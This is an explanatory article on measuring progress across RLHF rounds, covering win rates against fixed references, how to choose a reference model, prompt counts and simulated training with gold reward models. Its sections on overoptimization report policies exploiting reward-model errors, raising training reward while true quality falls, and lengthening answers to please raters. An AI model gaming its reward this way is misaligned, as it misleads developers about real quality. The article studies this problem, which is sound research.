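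The RLHF policy gives clearer evidence that a win rate against the supervised model can be misleading. It had the highest win rate against that model, which put it about 104 Elo points above Nash-MD with a 12.5% share. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that it would win 64% of direct comparisons with that Nash-MD policy, but it won 40%. This result reversed the order that the reference suggested, though the preferences weren't circular, since both policies beat the supervised model. The two win rates against the supervised model were so close to 100% that they differed by only 16 comparisons out of 2,000.

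Nash-MD with a 12.5% share beat every other policy in the experiment, with win rates of at least 53.0%. It would have tied for sixth of the 13 if they were ranked by win rate against the supervised model. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't intend the experiment to show which method is best, partly because the RLHF policy used a reward model and the others used a preference model.

A preference model could also make rounds easier to compare. Munos and colleagues expect developers to be able to keep the same preference model from round to round and add new data to it, instead of starting again as with a reward model. With limited data, however, a preference model can be less accurate on unfamiliar answers. In their tests, it was about 78% accurate, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

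A developer cannot test a version against every possible opponent, but can apply the same principle by reporting the version's lowest win rate against a few different ones. In the first worked example, the developer would test B against A as well as C, and B's lowest win rate would be 0% instead of 100%.

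## Which model makes a good reference

Most developers who track progress this way use one reference, and they usually choose it before they know how strong the later versions will be. Two recent studies tested many candidate references. Both found problems with references far stronger than the models under test, but they reached different conclusions about whether there is a simple rule for choosing a good one.

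### Twenty-two candidates on Arena-Hard

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 chatbots as both a contestant and a reference on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five open language models each judged all 231 pairs of chatbots on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They rated each comparison as a clear win, a slight win, a tie, a slight loss or a clear loss.

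Because the team had results for every pair of chatbots, they could work out what ranking a developer with only one reference would have seen. They ranked the chatbots by their results against each candidate reference, then compared each ranking with the one from a Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also compared each ranking with the human one from Chatbot Arena. The table shows six of the 22 references, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

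| Reference | Tau with the full ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, of 231 | Tau with the human ranking | Informative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | 5 | .514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | .948 | 6 | .486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | 11 | .581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | .844 | 18 | .571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | 20 | .448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | .818 | 21 | .324 | 45.5% |

In the full ranking, o3 was at the top, Gemma 3 27B in the middle and Llama 4 Maverick near the bottom. Tau is highest when the reference ranks near the middle and falls toward both ends of the ranking.

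The result for o3 is the most convincing because it was the worst reference with all five judges, whether the team compared its ranking with the full ranking or the human one. The evidence on weak models as references is less clear. Llama 4 Maverick was the second-worst reference for reproducing DeepSeek-V3's full ranking, but it did better than average with both GPT-OSS judges. Those judges may have ranked Maverick higher than DeepSeek-V3 did, since the order of the chatbots changed from judge to judge.

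The human column is a poor guide to which reference is best. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking had a tau of only .495 with the human ranking, so Qwen3 32B appears to have agreed with humans better than the full tournament did, with less than a tenth of the comparisons. This could be chance, since the best of 22 candidates will usually look better than it is, or the reference's quirks may have happened to offset the judge's. Qwen3 235B came second in the human column although it was one of the worst at reproducing the judge's ranking.

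Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. The full rankings' tau with the human ranking differed by .181 between the best and worst judges, and by .162 to .295 between the best and worst references, depending on the judge. (These gaps come from the detailed tables, which give .257 for DeepSeek-V3, while the text gives .19.) Much of the difference between references is due to o3. Without it, the gaps shrink to between .133 and .200, still similar to the gap between judges.

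The team repeated the experiment with 11 older chatbots on AlpacaEval. With either Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the reference, only one of the 55 pairs came out in the wrong order. Six pairs were wrong with GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), which appears to be AlpacaEval 2.0's own baseline, and 11 were wrong with the much weaker Falcon 40B.

Adding prompts did not make up for a bad reference. On Arena-Hard, the average reference agreed with the human ranking about as well as the full tournament did once the test had around 600 prompts, but o3 stayed far behind even with all 750. Adding references did help, but it required more comparisons. Choosing a better single reference made a large difference by itself. In this experiment, a randomly chosen reference had an average tau of .92 with the full ranking, compared with .82 for o3.

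### Informative prompts

o3 did badly as a reference because it won too often. It beat all the other chatbots on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt that they all lose gives little information about which of them is better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference. Suppose a reference faces 21 models on one prompt, beats 11 and loses to 10. The prompt is informative for every pair of one loser and one winner, which is 110 of the 210 pairs. It would be informative for only 54 pairs if the reference beat 18 models and lost to three, and for no pairs if the reference beat all 21. On average, a prompt was informative for 45% of pairs with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share. References with higher shares tended to reproduce the full ranking better, and the share accounted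 for 59% of the variance in tau.

These shares depend on the five-point scale. If two models both lose to o3, but one loses slightly and the other clearly, the prompt counts as informative, whereas an ordinary win rate treats both as losses. Because o3 beat everyone on about two thirds of the prompts, at most about a third could have been informative for an ordinary win rate. A developer with a strong reference therefore has good reason to record the size of each win or loss.

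### How many prompts are enough

To compare two models through a reference, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test. It ignores the uninformative prompts and checks whether one model did better on significantly more than half of the others. Suppose the better model comes out ahead on 55% of the informative prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the standard formula gives

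n = ((1.645 · 0.5 + 0.842 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

The 1.645 comes from the significance level, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the margin over an even split. All 617 prompts must be informative, so the total number of prompts needed is 617 divided by the share that are informative.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
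|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60:40 split but not a 55:45 split, even with the most informative reference. When 54% of prompts were informative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference, needed about 930 prompts to detect the 55:45 split, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

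The calculation is for a test that detects only improvement. A round of RLHF can also make a model worse, and detecting a change in either direction takes 783 informative prompts for the same edge, or 1,284 to 1,740 prompts in total.

The same numbers show why a direct comparison is so efficient. Suppose the new version beats the reference 70% of the time, the old version beats it 60% of the time, and their results on each prompt are independent. Only the new version beats the reference on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of prompts, and only the old version does on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The new version therefore wins 61% of these informative prompts (28 of every 46), the same share that Bradley-Terry predicts for a direct comparison. Under these assumptions, the reference affects only how many prompts are informative, not how they split. In a direct comparison without ties, every prompt is informative, so 617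 would be enough to detect a 55:45 edge.

### Agreement on models that are nearly equal

Developers often trust a benchmark because it ranks models much as human voters do. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that this agreement is usually measured on models of very different strength, while developers use the benchmarks to compare similar ones. They recalculated Kendall's tau between the benchmark rankings and Chatbot Arena's human ranking, using only pairs of models with close benchmark scores.

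| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | .869 | .730 | .517 | .196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | .815 | .763 | .616 | .319 |
| Arena-Hard | .773 | .470 | .325 | .207 |

A tau of .869 means that the benchmark and the human ranking agree on about 93% of pairs. At .196 they agree on about 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Gains of around two points are typical of recent work using these benchmarks, according to Xu, Gaur and colleagues, so many published gains fall in the range where agreement is worst.

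Some of this drop is unavoidable. A two-point gap on 805 prompts is about the size of the sampling error, so the benchmark would often get the order wrong even with a perfect judge, and the human ranking has errors too. The estimate itself is also rough, with a standard error of about .14 if it came from about 50 independent pairs.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, left out pairs of models whose Chatbot Arena confidence intervals overlapped, to deal with errors in the human ranking. Automatic rankings of the remaining pairs still became much less reliable as the gap in human scores narrowed, so uncertain human scores do not fully explain the drop in reliability. Gao, Liu and colleagues also consider comparing checkpoints from the same pretrained model an important use of these benchmarks.

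But two chatbots with similar scores may have different strengths. If one is better at code and the other at writing, a small difference in how the judge and the voters value these skills can reverse their order. Successive versions of one chatbot usually have more in common, which should make them easier to compare. But training can teach a model to exploit whatever the judge overrates, and the newer version has had more of that training. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

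### References in human votes

Xu, Gaur and colleagues also tested references without using a language model as judge. They took 55,000 published votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 64 models, and chose the ten models with the most votes as references. For each reference, they ranked the other models by their win rates against it and compared this ranking with Chatbot Arena's official one.

Claude Instant 1 did best, with a tau of .583. The preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0's baseline, did worst, with .399. All ten values look poor beside the benchmark results, but they are based on much less data. The references averaged about 4,900 votes each. Spread evenly over 63 opponents, that is 78 votes per opponent, which gives each win rate a standard error of nearly six points. A shortage of votes can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo came last, though, since it had more votes than any other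 reference.

The team then divided the models into four groups by strength and checked how well each reference ranked the models within each group. References generally did best with models near their own strength. GPT-4 Turbo was the best reference for the strongest quarter but did poorly on the rest. For the weakest quarter, the best reference came from the group just above it. A reference with a poor overall result may therefore still be the right one for a particular stage of training.

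The pattern mostly disappeared when the judge was a language model. On AlpacaEval, Xu, Gaur and colleagues ranked 46 models against 20 references. The table gives the average tau between these rankings and the human ranking for references of each strength.

| Strength of the reference | All pairs | Less than 20 points apart | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
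| Strongest quarter | .745 | .627 | .221 | .123 |
| Second quarter | .752 | .634 | .172 | −.006 |
| Third quarter | .742 | .621 | .217 | .070 |
| Weakest quarter | .705 | .575 | .303 | .136 |

The weakest references did worst over all pairs. On the closest pairs, they did slightly better than the others, but every group's tau was near zero. They were also generally the best at ranking models within a single quarter. Xu, Gaur and colleagues conclude that there is no clear strategy for choosing a reference from the strength of the models under test, and that developers must keep reconsidering the choice as models improve.

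### WildBench's three references

Using several references might make the choice less important. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that comparing every model with a single reference can give noisy and biased results. Their benchmark uses 1,024 tasks from real conversations and compares each model with three references of different strength, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. A clear win scores 1, a slight win 0.5, a tie 0, a slight loss -0.5 and a clear loss -1. The final score is the average over all three references.

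When Lin and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 14 models, Haiku alone did as well as all three references together. The Pearson correlation, which also accounts for the size of the differences between models, was .974 with Haiku, .973 with the combined score, .965 with Llama and .961 with GPT-4 Turbo. These correlations are very close, but Haiku, the reference of middling strength, came out slightly ahead, as the middling reference did in the later Arena-Hard experiment.

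*The Progress Illusion* is more favourable to the combined score. Over 21 models, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was .900 for the combined score, .890 for Haiku alone and .852 for each of the other two references. Among models less than two points apart, tau was .455 for the combined score, 0 for Haiku and negative for the other two. But there were only 11 such pairs, and the combined score ordered eight of them correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. Among models less than ten points apart, tau was about the same for Haiku alone (.543) and the combined score (.538).

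Using three references also takes three times as many judgements. To test whether variety helps without the extra judgements, Xu, Gaur and colleagues returned to AlpacaEval, drew one reference at random for each prompt, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. They tried six mixtures of strong and weak references. None gave a consistent improvement, and tau over all pairs ranged from .672 to .717, no better than most single references had achieved. A developer who can collect three times as many judgements could also keep one reference and triple the number of prompts, but neither WildBench experiment tested this.

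### Where the studies disagree

The two studies agree that a leading model can be a bad reference, even though benchmark maintainers often choose one. In *The Progress Illusion*, the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was the worst reference in human votes. In the 2026 experiments, o3 was the worst reference on Arena-Hard, and GPT-4 Turbo (Preview) was one of the worst on AlpacaEval. Both studies also found that a very weak reference is risky. Falcon 40B and ChatGLM2 6B, both very weak models, were each the worst reference on AlpacaEval in one of the studies.

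The two studies disagree about the models in between. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mediocre reference, whereas Xu, Gaur and colleagues found no rule for AlpacaEval. They may disagree partly because they compared the rankings with different standards. The case for a mediocre reference is clearest when the standard is the judge's own full ranking, which already includes the comparisons with the reference. A ranking based on a single reference can match that standard closely and still contain all the judge's mistakes. When the standard is human opinion, the judge's errors may hide any benefit from a better reference.

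How the studies grouped references could also matter. *The Progress Illusion* averages over three to eight references in each quarter, so one very bad reference would have less effect. Its strongest group also had no model as dominant as o3. GPT-4o Mini, which had the highest win rate in that group, won only 45% of comparisons with AlpacaEval's baseline. A top model may be only a little worse as a reference unless it also wins nearly every comparison.

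### From leaderboards to training rounds

Both studies ranked many different chatbots, mostly from different developers. A developer who trains in rounds has a few related versions and already expects them to improve in order. The developer needs to know how large the last gain was and whether it was real. Kendall's tau doesn't measure this, because a reference can give the right order for five versions but a very poor estimate of the gaps between them.

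The argument about informative prompts also applies to two versions of one chatbot. If the reference beats both versions on a prompt, that prompt doesn't help us tell which is better. But the percentages from Arena-Hard don't apply, since two versions of one chatbot will probably get the same verdict more often than two unrelated chatbots. Having fewer informative prompts isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because for a given change in win rate, the split among them is more lopsided when there are fewer of them, as in the earlier example where pairing made a four-point gain easier to detect.

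Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "mediocre" is relative to the models under test, and that the reference has to become stronger as they do. A developer who freezes the reference can't follow this advice exactly. The closest equivalent is to choose a model that will be in the middle of the range once training is finished, which requires forecasting how much the rounds will add. A reference of similar strength is the most informative, but it may also produce more circular preferences.

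The advice for smaller comparisons fits RLHF better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend the following:

- If there is a natural baseline, meaning one model with which all the others should be compared, use it as the reference, but don't draw conclusions about other pairs. In a test of a new training method against a similar existing one, for example, the newly trained model should be the reference.
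- If there are no more than three models and no natural baseline, compare every pair. Three models make three pairs, so this needs no more judgements than comparing each with an outside reference.
- If there are more models but only some comparisons matter, make those comparisons directly.
- If a full ranking is necessary, avoid the strongest and weakest models as references, try the candidates on a small sample first, and report the share of informative prompts.

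For a series of RLHF rounds, the supervised model can serve as the natural baseline, because every version is supposed to improve on it. A win rate against it can support the claim that the fifth version is better than the supervised model, but by this advice, the claim that the fifth is better than the fourth needs a direct comparison between those two. With five rounds, comparing every version with the supervised model takes five sets of judgements. Also comparing each version with its predecessor brings the total to nine, because the first version's predecessor is the supervised model. Comparing all six models with one another takes 15.

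A developer with only one or two early versions would be safer running the trial on a few hundred prompts rather than ten. In the 2026 study, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references, and the estimated shares correlated with the full results at .86 or more. But these results came from 30 repetitions with different samples, and averaging over the repetitions may have made them look more reliable than a single trial would be. With three models there are only three pairs, so ten prompts provide 30 comparisons of verdicts for each reference.

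### A choice for five rounds

Suppose a developer expects five rounds of RLHF to add 60 Elo points each. They are considering three references: the supervised model, a middling outside model 150 points stronger, and a leading competitor 400 points stronger. The table assumes Bradley-Terry, no ties, and independent results for the two versions on each prompt. The last two rows use the same sign test as before. A 60-point gain means a 58.5% win rate in a direct comparison, which takes about 210 informative prompts to detect.

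| | Supervised model | Middling model | Strong competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the first version | 59% | 37% | 12% |
| Win rate of the fifth version | 85% | 70% | 36% |
| Informative prompts, first and second versions | 47% | 49% | 25% |
| Informative prompts, fourth and fifth versions | 29% | 45% | 44% |
| Prompts needed, first and second versions | 450 | 430 | 840 |
| Prompts needed, fourth and fifth versions | 720 | 470 | 480 |

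The middling model is the most efficient reference over the whole series. The supervised model is nearly as good at first, but comparisons against it require about 50% more prompts by the last round. The competitor is inefficient in the early rounds instead, because it beats the early versions so often that an 805-prompt test would probably be too small to confirm the second round's gain.

With 805 prompts, the supervised model is still the better choice, because the developer can detect every expected gain and the series starts at 50%. With only 500 prompts, the middling model would be better, despite losing that clear starting point. To find one, the developer could compare the supervised model with a few candidates and look for one that the supervised model beats about 30% of the time. With 200 prompts, that win rate would have a standard error of about three percentage points, or 27 Elo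 points, which is accurate enough for choosing a reference.

The forecast could be wrong, and each round might add only 20 points. Confirming the fifth round's gain would then take about 4,000 prompts with the supervised model as the reference, 3,800 with the middling model and 7,600 with the competitor. Comparing the fourth and fifth versions directly would take about 1,900. When progress is slow, replacing the supervised model with a middling one hardly helps, and the developer should spend the extra judgements on direct comparisons.

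A comparison with the competitor could wait until a version is a candidate for release, with a result from the first round for context.

If the developer stores every version's answers, they can choose a mid-strength reference later. In this example, the third version is 180 points above the supervised model, close to the middle of the range. A judge can compare its stored answers with those of every other version, including earlier ones. This gives the developer a second complete series of win rates without an outside model, though the third version may share weaknesses with the others that an outside model would expose.

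## Simulated RLHF where the true preference is known

Nobody knows exactly what users prefer, so a developer can't check a rising win rate against their true preferences. In a simulation, researchers define the true preference by replacing the human raters with a language model or a large reward model. They use this simulated rater to label the training comparisons, then train a smaller reward model and a policy as usual. At any point, they can score the policy's answers with the simulated rater to see whether quality has kept up with the training reward.

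According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but true quality often starts to fall after an initial improvement. Researchers call this overoptimization.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that later studies copied. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and called it the gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model never changed, its scores put every policy on a common scale, which developers don't have in practice.

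The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the training reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted this formula:

gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced this loss.

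### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated the raters with language models and measured progress by win rate. They built 13 simulated raters from GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, with different instructions and examples. To imitate human inconsistency in the training labels, they randomly reversed about a quarter of the verdicts. AlpacaEval later grew out of this project.

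The same 13 annotators, without the coin tosses, evaluated each policy by comparing its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts. In a parallel experiment, 16 crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the results. The supervised model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers.

| System | Win rate, simulated annotators | Win rate, human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, asked for under 1,000 characters | 61.4% | 52.9% |
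| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

In the rows for PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, the two columns describe different systems, because each column's reward models were trained on labels from its own annotators. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across all the systems. The win rates differed by several points, but PPO's gain over the supervised model was almost the same, at 72 Elo points in the simulation and 75 with people.

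### The downturn and the judge that missed it

Dubois and colleagues then trained PPO for longer and drew more answers for best-of-n and expert iteration. With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose and then fell while the training reward kept increasing. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. PPO ran for 390 steps, but its win rate peaked after 40 to 80, so a developer who watched only the reward could have trained for roughly five to ten times as long as was useful.

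By the counting argument used earlier for best-of-n sampling, the reward model scores the best of 1,024 answers above the best of 16 about 98% of the time. But human judges preferred the best of 16 to text-davinci-003's answer in 51% of comparisons, and the best of 1,024 in 50.7%.

In a third version of the experiment, a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the judgments. Win rates kept rising with the reward instead of turning down, and best-of-1,024 scored far above PPO, which contradicted the human results. Yet the GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority on 65% of individual comparisons, about as often as another human did (66%). High agreement on individual comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reveal overoptimization.

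But GPT-4's labels also produced a different reward model, so its leniency as a judge may not be the main reason. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. GPT-4's more consistent labels probably produced a reward model with fewer errors to exploit.

A follow-up experiment with best-of-n supports this explanation. Without added label noise, win rates kept rising whether the labels came from GPT-4 or from all 13 annotators. Adding noise produced most of the downturn, and 25% was the lowest tested reversal rate at which it appeared. Human judges also gave the PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels a 50% win rate, compared with 44% for the supervised model, so those labels did support real progress. A cleaner test of GPT-4 as a judge would have it compare answers from the overoptimised policies trained on human labels.

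### How independent the judge has to be

The crowdworkers whose judgments showed the downturn came from the same group that had labelled the training data. They could still detect it because the policy was exploiting the reward model's mistakes about their preferences. A judge can therefore share the training raters' preferences, as long as it doesn't repeat the reward model's errors. Because the reference model, text-davinci-003, stayed the same throughout, a fall in the win rate beyond sampling error had to come from the policy.

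A second reward model, like the one Meta used to check Llama 2-Chat, offers less protection because it can learn the same errors from the same labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots. The team used one reward model for reinforcement learning, then calculated win rates with both that model and another that compares two answers directly. Both reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned from the same preference data. Meta also used human comparisons and tests on live users, which could catch errors the two models shared.

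Fresh verdicts don't remove the raters' own biases, however. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. PPO on human labels lengthened the average answer from 278 characters to 683 by step 40. Some of PPO's higher win rate may therefore reflect the raters' preference for longer answers.

Simulated judges can also reward a policy for things people don't value. When Dubois and colleagues had people judge the best PPO policy from the noisy simulation, it won 43% of comparisons against the reference model, no better than the supervised model's 44%. With simulated judges, PPO had raised the win rate against the same reference by ten points. Keeping the reference fixed couldn't correct this, because the simulated and human judges disagreed about which answers were better.

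### Four rounds against one gold model

AlpacaFarm's main experiments covered only one round of preference collection. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in what they describe as the first systematic study of overoptimization in iterated RLHF. They tracked mean gold scores and did not report win rates, so their results show whether repeated rounds improve the policy but don't directly test whether a win rate against a fixed reference would have measured the improvement correctly.

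The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AlpacaFarm project. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model's scores determined which answer was preferred. The team then trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen prompts.

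The team varied how each round used the results of earlier ones:

- For preference data, they used only the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample from every round with a constant total size.
- For the reward, they used the newest reward model, averaged the scores of all the reward models, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters.
- For the policy's starting point, they used the supervised model, the previous round's policy, or a blend that moved only part of the way towards that policy.

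Overoptimization decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved far from the supervised model. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances when each round restarted from the supervised model. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small gap between the training reward and the gold score remained after four.

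Keeping all the preference data worked best. This could be mainly because the reward model had more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The constant-size sample, which also included old comparisons, was only slightly better than using the newest 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the first-round collapse may be partly due to a shortage of data. But the amount of data can't explain all the progress, since using only the newest 1,000 comparisons still gave a large improvement over the first round.

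Combining reward models made little difference with the 70-million-parameter models. With 160 million parameters, averaging the reward models' scores or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice for the policy. When training continued from the previous policy instead, that policy's flaws carried over into the next round, and the mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The blend improved steadily on average but couldn't fix the most badly overoptimised runs. The drawback of restarting is that each round has to relearn what the last one achieved. It also means that each version's win rate against the supervised model would measure the result of one fresh training run with better reward models.

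Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from extra rounds. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, their formula adds β · d · log k to the gold score. The second round adds 0.69 · β · d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Wolf and colleagues' similar-looking plateau doesn't confirm the formula, because their best policies returned to the starting point in every round instead of continuing from where the last round ended.

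### When retraining makes the errors worse

Retraining the reward model doesn't always help. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the policy's answers become the next reward model's training data. They use the term "alignment collapse" to describe how a policy can exploit a blind spot in the reward model, fill the new data with answers that exploit it, and so reinforce the error.

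In Gauthier and colleagues' analysis, a change to the policy affects the reward by changing both which answers the current reward model scores and what the next reward model learns. Ordinary RLHF accounts for only the first effect. They add a penalty that approximates the second, and report that it prevented collapse in small simulations and in training with Llama-3.2-1B.

Their small-scale tests suggest that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model is too simple to represent the true preference. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that larger reward models gave better results. But collapse isn't inevitable, since their results improved over the rounds even when each reward model learned only from the latest policy's answers and the policy restarted from the supervised model.

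### How the mean score and the win rate can disagree

The gold scores in these studies can't simply stand in for win rates. Suppose the reference's answer scores 0 on each of 100 prompts and the judge always picks the answer with the higher gold score. Three successive versions might have these results:

| Version | Gold scores of its 100 answers | Win rate | Mean gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 60 at +1, 40 at −1 | 60% | +0.20 |
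| Round 4 | 70 at +1, 25 at −1, 5 at −10 | 70% | −0.05 |
| Round 5 | 50 at +1, 45 at −1, 5 at +10 | 55% | +0.55 |

In round four, the win rate rises by ten points while the mean falls. The five terrible answers lower the mean by half a point, but each loses only one comparison, the same as an answer slightly worse than the reference's. In round five, five brilliant answers raise the mean even though the version wins less often.

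If the size of a score has a real meaning, such as how much harm an answer does, the mean score is a better measure of progress than win rate. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), win rate is unsuitable for rewards on an absolute scale because a small win and a large one should count differently, but it is a natural choice when the rewards come only from binary preferences.

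Gold reward models usually learn from such preferences, which provide little information about extreme scores. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer that scores 5 points below the reference's loses 99.3% of the time, and one 10 points below loses 99.995% of the time. Raters would have to make several hundred comparisons to tell the two apart. If the five terrible answers in round four scored −5 instead of −10, the mean would be +0.20, the same as in round three, so the apparent decline depends on scores that the preference data barely constrain.

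*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that expected reward and win rate agree up to a constant factor when every answer is either good or bad. If 70% of a version's answers and 60% of the reference's are good, and ties count as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the ten-point difference, or 55%.

Because means can hide differences in the tails, Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of training and gold scores. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. With little extra computation, researchers running a simulation could also report win rates. They would score the supervised model's answers to the same prompts with the gold model and count how often each version of the policy scored higher than the supervised model.

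### Cycles, shared errors and label noise

A gold reward model gives each answer a single score, so these simulations can't test what happens when a judge's preferences are circular. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the same objection to theoretical work that derives preferences from scores, since real preferences may be circular.

Whole policies can still beat each other in a circle under a gold model. The three versions in the earlier example, which Munos and colleagues also use, do this even though their average scores are equal. A chart of mean gold scores would show them as equal and would not show the cycle. AlpacaFarm's annotators don't share one score, so they could produce circular preferences between answers, but comparing every system only with text-davinci-003 can't reveal them.

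The gold model also has its own biases, and a policy that learns to satisfy them counts as better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. A small reward model might therefore share more errors with a gold model than with human raters, which would make overoptimization look milder than it is.

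Label noise is another difference. Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas people often contradict one another. Their policies overoptimised even with consistent labels, so noise isn't the only cause. But *AlpacaFarm* found that noise made the problem much worse, so a simulation without it may overstate how long a policy can safely train with human raters.
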